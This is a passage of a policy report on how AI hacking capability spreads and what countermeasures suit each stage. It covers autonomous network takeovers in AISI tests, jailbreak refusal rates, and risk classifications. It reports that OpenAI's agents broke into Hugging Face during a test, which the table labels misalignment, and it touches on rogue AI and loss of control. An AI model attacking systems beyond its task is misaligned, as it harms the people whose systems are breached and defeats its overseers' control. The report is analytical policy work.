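Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, to reduce its hacking ability. The company introduced the model on 23 October, twelve days before it released the weights. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33 per cent, so the removal prevented about a sixth of what would have been a 57.5-point increase.

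Much of the remaining hacking ability may come from general skill at programming, which Moonshot was trying to improve. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical computer tasks, compared with 58.2 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. If hacking and programming draw on the same skills, a developer can't remove most of a model's hacking ability without making it worse at programming, which customers pay for. The figures do not prove that the remaining ability comes from programming skill, because Moonshot may have missed some hacking material or chosen to remove only part of it.

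Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that outsiders could not check the model's results when Moonshot announced it. Now that the weights are public, researchers can test those results, but attackers can also try to train the missing knowledge back in. With 2.8 trillion weights, the model is far too large for a home computer, so for now states, companies and well-funded criminals gain the most from the release.

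Moonshot's precaution shows that a developer can change what spreads. But Kimi K3.1 Pro scored more than twice as high as its predecessor on the hacking test, so its release still gave attackers a more capable model.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

The most capable models were also improving. After Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, AISI spent five months building a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The network followed many recommended security practices, and AISI did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

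| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier simulated networks. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the test to last much longer.

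The conditions still favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses that a member of the public could not break into a real company just by pointing the released model at it. GPT-6 Astra was also less reliable in a separate test on real software and equipment. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that it solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones.

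OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given a general goal. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to receive this rating, and AISI considered the Zero Energy results consistent with the rating.

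Safeguards therefore matter a great deal. OpenAI reports that when testers tried to trick its models into giving forbidden help with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^10). In practice the attempts would not be independent, and one answer would not be enough for a complete attack. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so a persistent attacker may lose access.

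On the day AISI published its results, the NCSC called for a response to *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability* (2026). A week earlier, it had said that attackers' AI tools offered a typical attacker nothing new. The earlier statement was about the tools criminals were using, while the later one was about the best models available. At the end of 2026, people with little skill could carry out automated attacks on badly protected systems, but only two models, both from one company, had been shown to be able to take over a hardened network without help.

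### Was there an order?

The table sets out the harmful events by date.

| 2026 | Event | Who was responsible | AI's part | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI's agents, during a test | Carried out the attack | Accident (misalignment) |
| From August | Artex attacks, including those in South Korea | Mainly criminals | Automated known methods | Misuse |
| From September | Storm-0940's campaign | A group Microsoft links to China | Automated known methods | Misuse, probably driven by state rivalry |
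| October | Surge in Japanese breach reports | Mostly unidentified | Suspected in many cases | Probably misuse |
| Late October | Binance theft | North Korea, according to the FBI | Attackers hijacked the victim's tool | Misuse by a state |

The accident came first, criminal misuse about a month later and state use about a month after that. The three-stage claim predicts a different order, but these dates are not enough to establish a new one. State hackers try to avoid detection, so their first use of a tool may have come earlier than anyone knows. The order also changes if slightly earlier cases are included, because Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to automate much of a spying campaign.

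Rivalry between states continued as the ability spread. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could transform cyberattack and defence within months. China's top intelligence official voiced similar concerns. The Decoder reports that the American science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot of using the outputs of Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. The American and Chinese governments thus each had reason to treat the other country's AI companies as a security problem, while criminals in several countries were using the same free software.

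The evidence supports the claim better for misuse by people with few resources. The NCSC dates the rise in attacks to September, within about two months of Artex's release, and both the NCSC and the FBI attribute the attacks partly to cheap models. This supports the idea that misuse grows once access becomes easy. Artex and several stronger open-weight models appeared at around the same time, however, so the evidence doesn't show which contributed most. The prevalence of DeepSeek's cheap Flash models suggests that Artex mattered more than having the best available model.

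The ability to take over a hardened network has not yet spread in this way. In July, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for open-weight models. If the same lag applied to Zero Energy, counting from November, an open-weight model would succeed there between about March and June 2027. It could take longer, because open-weight models have lagged further behind on long attacks.

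## Do the right countermeasures change as a capability spreads?

Sorting risks by diffusion stage is useful only if different stages call for different measures. On the simplest view, they do. When a few states have a dangerous capability, they can make agreements and deter one another. When many laboratories have it, they need safety rules and inspectors. Once the public has it, governments have to limit access where they still can, police its use and strengthen society's defences. Much of the debate about AI policy concerns whether governments can keep a dangerous capability from reaching the public, and what they should do if they can't.

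### Deterrence and agreements between states

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rival states can deter each other, as nuclear powers do. It recommends that governments keep the most dangerous AI from terrorists, who are less predictable than states.

The deterrence part relies on the threat of sabotage. If one state came close to building an AI system powerful enough to dominate the others, or risked losing control of it, its rivals would try to disable the project. They could begin by spying on it and secretly corrupting the training, then openly launch cyberattacks on its data centres and, as a last resort, fire missiles at them. A state that expected this would have less reason to race. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and argue that it already exists in outline, because the largest data centres are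 easy to find and hard to protect. Burying one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one.

Deterrence works only when there are few actors. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it would lose much of its value if extremist groups or rogue governments acquired large numbers of AI chips. A state would also struggle to watch and threaten hundreds of projects at once.

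Even between two states, the threat of sabotage could make matters worse. In Schelling's model, a large advantage from striking first can make war certain. A government that expected an attack on its data centres might hide them, speed up its project or attack its rival's data centres first. To reduce this danger, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states explain in advance how they would respond to each kind of sabotage, build data centres far from cities and accept inspections.

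The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relies more on agreement. According to *Five Things* (mattsbiodefense, 2026), its plan is to slow AI development, make a deal with China and monitor the main sources of computing power, with the threat of destroying each other's computing in the background. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a voluntary pause unrealistic because, without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Monitoring would answer this objection if inspectors could find nearly all the relevant chips, which is much easier while frontier training needs enormous data centres.

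### Rules for many developers

Agreements between governments don't ensure that every developer is careful. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) expect choices about safeguards to vary more as the number of developers grows. The French company Mistral, for instance, released some models without safeguards so that users could develop their own. CBS News reported in *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* that three in five AI models failed a safety test by Tech Against Terrorism.

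Common rules could reduce these differences. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no generally adopted standard for deciding when or how to publish an advanced model's weights. It proposes tiers of openness, in which a risk assessment determines how freely a developer may release a model.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to test safeguards before release, but they doubt that licensing, as used for nuclear plants, would suit AI, because good practice can change every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They suggest making developers partly liable by default when someone uses their systems to cause great harm. This would give a large company a strong reason to improve its safeguards, but it would have much less effect on someone who removed the safeguards from a published model and put the result online anonymously, and no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

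In biology, Bostrom suggests background checks and monitoring for staff in some laboratories. He also suggests having a few closely watched companies supply synthetic DNA, instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine, so that inspectors have fewer places to cover. These measures target misuse, but most recorded laboratory infections and escapes came from errors in following procedures, which background checks would do little to prevent. A laboratory therefore needs different rules for accidents and for malicious insiders, even though both risks arise at the same stage of diffusion.

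### Can governments contain a fixed capability?

Nonproliferation means preventing more actors from acquiring a dangerous capability. For AI, Hendrycks and colleagues would have governments track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium. Companies would protect model weights from terrorists and rogue employees, train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, and check the identity of customers who need sensitive help. States would also agree to ban publication of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect companies to keep their weights safe from a superpower's spies. The necessary security could take years to build and would drive away many of the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend.

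In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2025) replies that such a policy would not work against terrorists for more than a couple of years. She distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A frontier target covers whichever systems are the most advanced at the time, and few actors can build these because they require ever more computing power. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack the power grid. An attacker needs only this fixed level, which becomes cheaper to reach every year.

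Toner asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon, and the level of enrichment, kept falling. At first governments could simply track large stocks and big enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective. Nuclear technology did not develop this way, which helps explain why the nuclear treaty could last for decades.

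Chip controls might delay an attacker until training costs fall within the attacker's budget. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a model to a given capability falls sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that first cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million after about 2.6 years and $10,000 after about 5.1. Controls that kept attackers away from large computing clusters could therefore gain a few years, provided nobody published or leaked a suitable model in the meantime. But companies have published comparable models within months.

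The argument depends largely on whether governments can stop publication. American law could not do this alone, because Chinese companies publish the leading open-weight models. Hendrycks and colleagues think China might cooperate, since terrorists with biological weapons would harm it too, and they point out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on dangerous materials despite their rivalry. Such cooperation is more plausible for virology than for hacking. Governments want hacking tools for themselves, and Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that a developer may be unable to remove most of a model's hacking ability without also making it worse at programming.

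The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Toner supports keeping new frontier models private temporarily, and has found that many people who call for nonproliferation actually want a delay of a year or two. *AI and Cheap Weapons* shares Toner's premise that dangerous AI is getting cheaper, but concludes that governments must act before the capability spreads.

Toner also makes two exceptions to her argument, for oversight of the frontier and for the loss of human control over AI systems. Export controls cannot stop someone from running eight chips in a basement, but they could limit who can build a cluster of several hundred thousand. On loss of control, she argues that societies have long adapted to dangerous tools in the wrong hands but have never dealt with machines more capable than people. Bernardi and colleagues do apply adaptation to a gradual loss of control, in which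 a society slowly hands over decisions to AI. The society could, for example, require human approval for important decisions, and it would have more time to respond than it would to a sudden escape.

If Toner is right about these exceptions, governments will need measures suited to capabilities that only a few actors have for as long as the frontier keeps advancing, even after older capabilities have reached the public. The appropriate stage would then depend on the capability, and no single stage would fit AI as a whole.

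### The adaptation buffer

Toner proposes instead using the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability, which she calls an adaptation buffer. Governments could use it to help the operators of power and water systems improve their security, or to build the newest AI into defensive software. They could also prepare for biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. Toner is not a specialist in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these as illustrations.

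The buffer is longer if the capability spreads later or if defenders see it coming sooner. If open-weight models lag the frontier by five months, and testers can predict a capability six months before it gets there, defenders have eleven months. Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had said its models were close to giving meaningful help. The Active Site trial that summer found no significant benefit to novices in the laboratory, so her warning may have been early. Preparing too early would waste fairly little in this case, because protective equipment and disease monitoring are also useful in natural outbreaks.

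Bernardi and colleagues set out more systematically what defenders could do. They describe five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Restrictions on AI act on the first two steps. Adaptation starts from the assumption that the capability will spread, and acts on the remaining steps in three ways.

| Kind of measure | What it does | Example for a terrorist cyberattack on the power grid |
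|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Makes harmful use harder or more costly for the attacker | International agreements to track and prosecute attackers |
| Defence | Makes it less likely that the attack succeeds | AI that finds and repairs flaws in the grid's software |
| Remedy | Limits the damage after a successful attack | Backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid |

These measures reinforce each other because their effects multiply. If avoidance halved the number of attempts, defence halved the chance that each succeeded, and remedy halved the damage from each success, the expected harm would fall to an eighth. This calculation is less helpful for an attack that could end civilization, since there might be nobody left to carry out the remedy.

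### Resilience or "extraordinary" restrictions

Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to adapt, which means repeatedly identifying risks, choosing responses and checking whether they work. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan use the word more broadly for the ability to withstand and adapt to harm. They prefer resilience to what they call extraordinary government intervention.

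A measure is more extraordinary, in their sense, if it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, burdens people who would not be responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. A measure can have these features to different degrees, and the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. An emergency order forbidding a company to publish a model would have all three. A law requiring hospitals to keep backup power would have at most the first.

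The American government's attempts to restrict encryption have been cited as a warning. Officials feared that strong encryption would hide criminals' messages, so they limited its export, proposed that the government should always have a way to read private communications, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations reversed most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

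Their example of resilience is software that automatically searches for security flaws. It has long been able to find far more flaws than any person could, and anyone could download it. Defenders gained more from it than attackers did, because they had better access to their own systems and paid for much of its development. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI could follow the same course, though they expect a difficult transition for schools, hospitals and other poorly defended organisations.

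Hendrycks and colleagues are less optimistic about defence. A web browser receives frequent updates, but a power station may run software with known flaws for years or even decades. Its operators may be unable to interrupt the service, the software's maker may have gone out of business, or other equipment may need the old version. They also think attackers have the advantage in biology, because a new treatment takes longer to develop than a pathogen takes to spread. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can intervene at each point. The better choice therefore depends on the target, and past success in securing browsers is weak evidence that defenders can secure old equipment in a waterworks.

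Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have neglected resilience. It requires money, legislation and cooperation between many agencies, while the executive can restrict a few companies by itself. This is a serious problem for their proposal, because resilience measures protect no one unless they are carried out. But if a country relied on restrictions alone, one discovery that made training much cheaper could leave it with no defence.

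### Pervasive surveillance

In the most extreme Type-1 cases, one person could kill hundreds of millions with common materials. Delay and ordinary resilience would not be enough, because the authorities would have to stop nearly every attempt. Bostrom argues that a general ability to survive such inventions would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" and the means to intervene immediately. In some cases governments would have to build this system before the invention existed, because the first attacks might come too soon afterwards.

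Bostrom does not claim that this argument settles whether such surveillance is desirable, and he writes that his paper leaves out other strongly relevant factors. One is the danger from the people who run the system. A government that could watch everyone could find its opponents before they organised, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian regime unshakable. The system could also be hard to dismantle, since the dangerous knowledge would remain.

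False alarms are another drawback of surveillance. Suppose one person in a million wants to cause mass destruction, which is Bostrom's guess. That would be 8,000 of the world's eight billion people. A surveillance system that identified 99 per cent of them and wrongly flagged only one innocent person in a thousand would flag 7,920 would-be attackers and about eight million innocent people, or roughly a thousand for every attacker. It would also miss 80 attackers.

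If one successful attack could devastate civilization, missing 80 attackers might be fatal, so even this very intrusive system would be inadequate. If each attacker could do much less damage, it would be harder to justify harming eight million innocent people with every search. A worldwide system would also need the consent of states that distrust each other, so governments would have to reduce their rivalry before the system could succeed against individuals.

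### Keeping a capability with a few actors

Restricting a capability leaves it with those who already have it. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that only an open-weight model can truly belong to its user, because a company can always change the terms for using a closed one. If most work came to depend on AI, people without their own models might have to accept whatever terms a few companies set. Bernardi and colleagues also list wider decision-making power as a benefit of publishing weights.

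Governments could gain too much power as well. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that enforcing nonproliferation would require licences for models and restrictions on publication, giving officials lasting authority over what people may research and build. Each new technology with dangerous uses could extend that authority further.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject the view that chip controls would lead to a single world government, and they call a policy of no restrictions neither credible nor coherent for national security. But they also see danger in one state gaining too much power, and they oppose a project to give one country a monopoly on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Rivals would not accept such a project and might take hostile countermeasures. Their strategy would instead keep several powerful states in balance, which protects states from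 each other more than it protects citizens from a government that controls the technology.

The objection is much stronger against restricting general-purpose AI than against restricting a narrow capability. Few people would lose political independence if a model refused to explain how to make a virus more contagious, and a company could still give verified virologists access. A ban on all capable open-weight models would affect nearly everyone. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges, however, that nobody can keep a published model from criminals. A government that wants to limit both criminal misuse and the loss of political independence should therefore restrict as narrow a capability as it can, though this is hard when the same skills serve good and bad purposes.

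### The Belfer Center's study of a first attack

In October 2026, four researchers examined how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to the first major terrorist attack involving AI. Their Belfer Center paper, *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, presents two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions.

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and one of the researchers, explained their reasoning in an interview for Pazzanese's (2026) *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. They count an attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars in damage. Casper expects the danger to come mainly from biological, chemical or cyber attacks. He thinks the attackers will probably use either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards.

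The response to an attack would depend on whether the attackers used a closed or an open-weight AI model. The company behind a closed model could ban them and search its records for others planning something similar. After an attack with an open-weight model, preventing a second one would depend much more on police and better defences.

Evidence already suggests that safeguards on closed models are weak. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) says the US Government Accountability Office reported on 18 November that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had produced viable plans for terrorist attacks. Antonia Juelich, who co-wrote the Belfer study, also interviewed former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram, who told her that they had begun using AI years earlier. Neither finding shows how much AI helped compared with other resources. A viable plan can also be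 hard to carry out, as the laboratory trials showed for biology.

Fifty deaths would be enough to meet the Belfer threshold, while Bostrom requires 1.2 billion for the devastation of civilization. The 1893 bombing of Barcelona's opera house, which killed 20 people and seriously injured 50, would also have met the Belfer threshold. The first major AI-enabled attack could therefore happen without any Type-1 vulnerability, and would not by itself justify the measures Bostrom considers for such a vulnerability. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", which would also favour steady improvements in policing and defence.

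Governments might still overreact. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) warns that a major attack could lead to heavy-handed regulation, including compulsory surveillance and limits on distributing models. Britain's Explosive Substances Act of 1883, a hurried response to the Fenian campaign, is still in force. Casper hopes that studying an attack in advance will allow a better-informed debate if one happens. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the US government require insurers to put a price on the most severe AI risks, as it has for years with hypothetical terrorist attacks.

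### Are a few months enough?

In 2026, open-weight models lagged behind the frontier by roughly three to seven months, depending on the ability and the test. The table compares a five-month buffer with how long various measures have taken.

| Measure | Evidence on timing | Are five months enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing major software | Some makers were fixing hundreds of flaws in one update within months of Mythos Preview | For many flaws |
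| Getting users to install repairs | WannaCry spread widely 59 days after Microsoft's patch | For careful organisations |
| Securing power and water systems | Some software stays unpatched for years or decades | No |
| Passing an emergency law | Parliament took one day in 1883 | Yes, at the risk of a bad law |
| Agreeing on international inspections | The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectorate after more than 50 years | Very unlikely |
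| Developing broad vaccines or antivirals | Many viruses still have no cure | No |

Claude Mythos Preview provided close to a trial of the adaptation buffer. In the roughly five months before a similarly capable open-weight model appeared, Project Glasswing's partners found thousands of serious flaws. Attacks still rose in the autumn, mostly through weaknesses that were already known. The buffer helped the makers of important software more than organisations that had neglected basic precautions. It may also have prevented attacks on the repaired flaws, though the statistics would not show this.

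Some countermeasures can work for longer than five months. Companies that rent out computers can cut off criminals until the model can run on a home computer, perhaps two years after the capability first appears. Policing can therefore keep working for some time after the model is published and its developer loses control of it.

Measures that take many years have to begin based on a forecast, before anyone has seen the capability. Toner warns that the buffer could still be too short, for example if a new technique suddenly made already public models much better at hacking. Artex had a similar effect in 2026 on cheap models that were already available, so defenders who waited for a more capable frontier model would have had no warning.

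## How do existing AI risk classifications treat spread?

The best response to a dangerous capability depends partly on who already has it, but most published classifications of AI risk do not record who does. They sort harms by cause or effect, and a harm's category stays the same whether ten people or ten million could cause it. Spread matters more in companies' safety thresholds, in European law and in an older framework for biological and chemical technologies.

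### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The largest collection of AI risks is a database run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They searched more than 17,000 documents, found 74 that proposed a suitable classification, and extracted 1,725 risks from them (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, *The AI risk repository*, 2026). Nine of the classifications and about 200 of the risks were added in December 2025 (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025).

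The researchers classify the cause of each risk by three factors. Entity is whether a human or an AI system makes the decision or takes the action that causes the risk. Intent is whether the harm is an expected result of pursuing a goal. Timing is whether the risk occurs before or after the model's deployment. They had enough information to classify 1,480 of the 1,725 risks this way.

| Factor | Shares of the classified risks |
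|---|---|
| Entity | AI 42%, human 38%, both or unclear 21% |
| Intent | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, unclear about 30% |
| Timing | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, both or unclear 25% |

Timing here refers to a stage in a model's life, and does not depend on how many people have access. Only selected organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview, while anyone could download the similarly capable GLM-5.3 five months later. An attack using either model would count as "post-deployment", although far more people could use GLM-5.3 for one. Access can also widen before deployment. If thieves copied an unreleased model, the theft would be a pre-deployment risk even if they passed the model to a thousand other people.

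Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their timing categories are a simplification, because companies now deploy, monitor and retrain models in continuous cycles. Splitting the period after deployment into shorter stages would help, but the categories would still describe the developer's schedule rather than who can use the model.

The percentages measure how often people who write about AI list a kind of risk, and the same danger may appear in dozens of frameworks. The database does not record how likely or severe each risk is, so the figure of 62 per cent is not evidence that most of the harm from AI will come after deployment.

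A separate classification sorts the risks by type of harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. AI help with hacking fits at least two subdomains, one for cyberattacks and weapons (under malicious actors) and one for AI with dangerous capabilities (under the safety of AI systems). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) places a harm in the first if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and in the second if it could equally come from misuse, misalignment or accident. By this rule, the criminal attacks with Artex, the free program that automates hacking, belong in the first. The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test, fits the second better. The subdomain depends on how the harm came about, so it would be the same if only one company had such a model.

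Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate all 24 subdomains over the next five years. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, meaning races between developers or states, had the highest average severity, both at 3.49 out of 5. Weapons and cyberattacks came next. The experts estimated that, without new measures by organisations and governments, the chance of a catastrophe would be 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities and 16.6 per cent for competitive dynamics. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

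The experts expected rivalry and misuse to be among the worst dangers in the same five years, which is hard to reconcile with a simple succession of stages. But their answers are opinions, and the survey treated 2025 to 2030 as a single period, so an expert who thought rivalry would matter most in 2026 and misuse in 2029 could not express this in the ratings.

### Four sources and four areas

Two of the best-known short classifications each have four categories. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) distinguishes malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks.

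Malicious use corresponds roughly to Google DeepMind's misuse, the AI race to its structural risks, and rogue AIs to its misalignment. The two classifications differ mainly on accidents. Organisational risks arise from complex AI systems and from the companies that build them, for example when a company neglects safety research or lets a model leak. Google DeepMind's category of mistakes is narrower. It covers cases where an AI system causes harm without knowing that it will, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line that needs maintenance. If the system knew that its action would cause harm its developer did not intend, the case would be misalignment.

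The 2023 paper discusses spread in several places but does not make it a category. Under malicious use, Hendrycks and colleagues write that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people with the necessary skills and technology. They cite an estimate of 30,000 such people and expect AI assistants to multiply this number, and therefore the risk, many times over. This is the N × p calculation for independent actors. It holds only if the newcomers are as likely to attack, and to succeed, as the people who already had the skills.

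They also distinguish "bottom-up" misuse by citizens from "top-down" misuse by governments or companies that use AI to entrench their power. Terrorism becomes more likely as access widens, but a permanent dictatorship becomes more likely if access stays narrow. Misuse can therefore be the main danger at the start of a technology's spread as well as at the end, whereas the three-stage claim places it only at the end.

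In this scheme, bioterrorism comes under malicious use, but cyberwarfare comes under the AI race. One reason may be that Hendrycks and colleagues thought perhaps only states could carry out a cyberattack that damaged physical infrastructure. Their example is a Russian military unit that cut the power to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine for several hours in 2015. But they also expected AI to make such attacks easier. If a criminal gang blacked out a city, the attack would fit their definition of malicious use. Such attacks would then have moved from the AI race category to malicious use as access widened, although the paper does not describe this change.

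The paper classifies leaks and thefts as organisational risks, even when the thief is malicious. In one of its hypothetical stories, a biotechnology company releases a model to approved researchers, it leaks within weeks, and an extremist group uses it to design a virus. The leak is an organisational failure and the attack is malicious use. If the company had cut security spending to beat a competitor, the race between them would also be a cause. A change in who has access to the model links these categories, but none of them records that change.

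Google DeepMind sorts AI risks into areas mostly by who, if anyone, has bad intentions. Misuse means that a user deliberately gets an AI system to cause harm "against the intent of the developer". Under this definition, the same kind of attack can start or stop counting as misuse as the technology spreads. If an intelligence agency trains a hacking model and uses it to attack a rival, the attack is not misuse, because the developer wanted it. It becomes misuse if criminals steal the model and use it in the same way. Once training is cheap enough for criminals to build their own model, the attack is no longer misuse, because the criminals are both user and developer.

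Shah and colleagues would probably accept that such cases fall between the areas. They write that their list is "not a categorization", because the areas overlap and do not cover everything. They aimed to group risks that call for similar countermeasures. Their test for structural risks is much like the one in the 2019 division into misuse, accident and structure. Allan Dafoe is an author of both papers.

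A classification that groups risks by countermeasure ought to account for spread, because spread changes which countermeasures work. Shah and colleagues note that AI could greatly increase the number of people able to cause severe harm, and their main response to misuse is to keep dangerous capabilities away from bad actors. They propose securing the weights, training models to refuse, monitoring users and restricting access to approved customers. These measures become much less effective once people can download a comparable model. The main measure left on their list is using AI to strengthen society's defences, for instance by quickly repairing flaws in critical infrastructure. Yet the risk is classified as misuse both before and after the release.

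### Training, deployment and diffusion

The researcher Stephen Clare has proposed a model that links kinds of AI risk to the stages of training, deployment and diffusion. Training can produce a misaligned system. Deployment lets people misuse even a system that does what its user wants. Diffusion brings systemic risks, which arise as AI takes over more of the work of companies, governments and armed forces. Businesses might delegate so many decisions to AI that nobody could oversee them, or automated armies might escalate a war before commanders could stop it. Competition makes every stage riskier because it encourages developers to shorten testing.

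Clare uses "diffusion" to mean that AI becomes part of everyday economic and political life, not that a given capability reaches actors with fewer resources. Either can happen without the other. Every criminal might obtain a hacking model that ordinary businesses hardly use, or one company might run much of an economy with a model that nobody else can copy.

The order is also different. Clare's model runs from misalignment, a form of accident risk, to misuse and then to systemic risk, which is largely structural. The three-stage claim also puts accident before misuse, but it puts structural risk first. The models are easier to reconcile if structural risk can arise twice, first from a race to build the technology and later from widespread dependence on it. Clare treats competition as a constant pressure, which allows for this.

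Clare warns that the risks almost certainly will not arrive in sequence. Catastrophic misuse could come before catastrophic misalignment if fairly weak systems were already useful to attackers. Several risks could also arise at once, and they can be hard to separate, since a misaligned AI system and a human attacker might damage the same infrastructure by the same means. In AI hacking, for example, the accident at Hugging Face in July 2026 preceded the wave of criminal attacks, which fits the model, but Anthropic had already reported a Chinese spying campaign using Claude in November 2025.

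*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), concludes that the same type of risk "could be realized at very different stages of AI development". This also complicates any scheme that ties each risk to one stage. The paper's example is a group that gains control of an AI system powerful enough to dominate the world. That would be misuse at the narrowest point of spread, because only one actor would have the system. Society might prevent misuse at that point and still suffer it years later, after the AI systems, the institutions or the relevant actors had changed.

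### Seven dimensions

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes each risk along seven dimensions instead of placing it in one category. The table defines the dimensions and gives Chin's profiles of two risks.

| Dimension | What it describes | Hacking | Geopolitical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether anyone means to do harm | Intentional | Unintentional |
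| Competency | Whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful | Success | Variable |
| Entity | Whether humans, AI or both cause it | Variable | Variable |
| Polarity | Whether one agent causes it or several interacting agents do | One agent | Variable |
| Linearity | Whether it follows a direct path or involves feedback and cascades | Direct | Feedback and cascades |
| Reach | Whether it mainly affects those involved or also outsiders | Those involved | Outsiders too |
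| Order | Whether it is an immediate effect or a consequence of one | Immediate | Consequence |

None of these dimensions measures how many actors have access. "Reach" concerns the victims. Polarity is more relevant, because interactions multiply as more agents have a capability, but it does not measure spread either. A million criminals who never interact would still be classified as separate single agents.

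Chin argues that AI changes too fast for static categories, but the profiles are also static because each risk has only one. The historical example for hacking is Stuxnet, malicious software that reportedly destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant. Stuxnet was a highly skilled operation connected with a dispute between states, but it has the same profile as a beginner's attack with Artex. The rivalry behind Stuxnet would appear separately, under geopolitical risk.

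The approach could easily include spread. Chin says that other useful dimensions may exist, and an eighth could record the least-resourced actor able to carry out the act. The paper already considers this informally when it cites the 2001 anthrax letters as a precedent for biological attacks and raises the concern that AI could let people with less specialised knowledge do something similar. Chin also cites an earlier scheme that sorts catastrophes by the maturity of AI and by whether humans or AI are in control. That scheme includes change over time, but it tracks what AI can do rather than who can use it.

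### Thresholds based on the user

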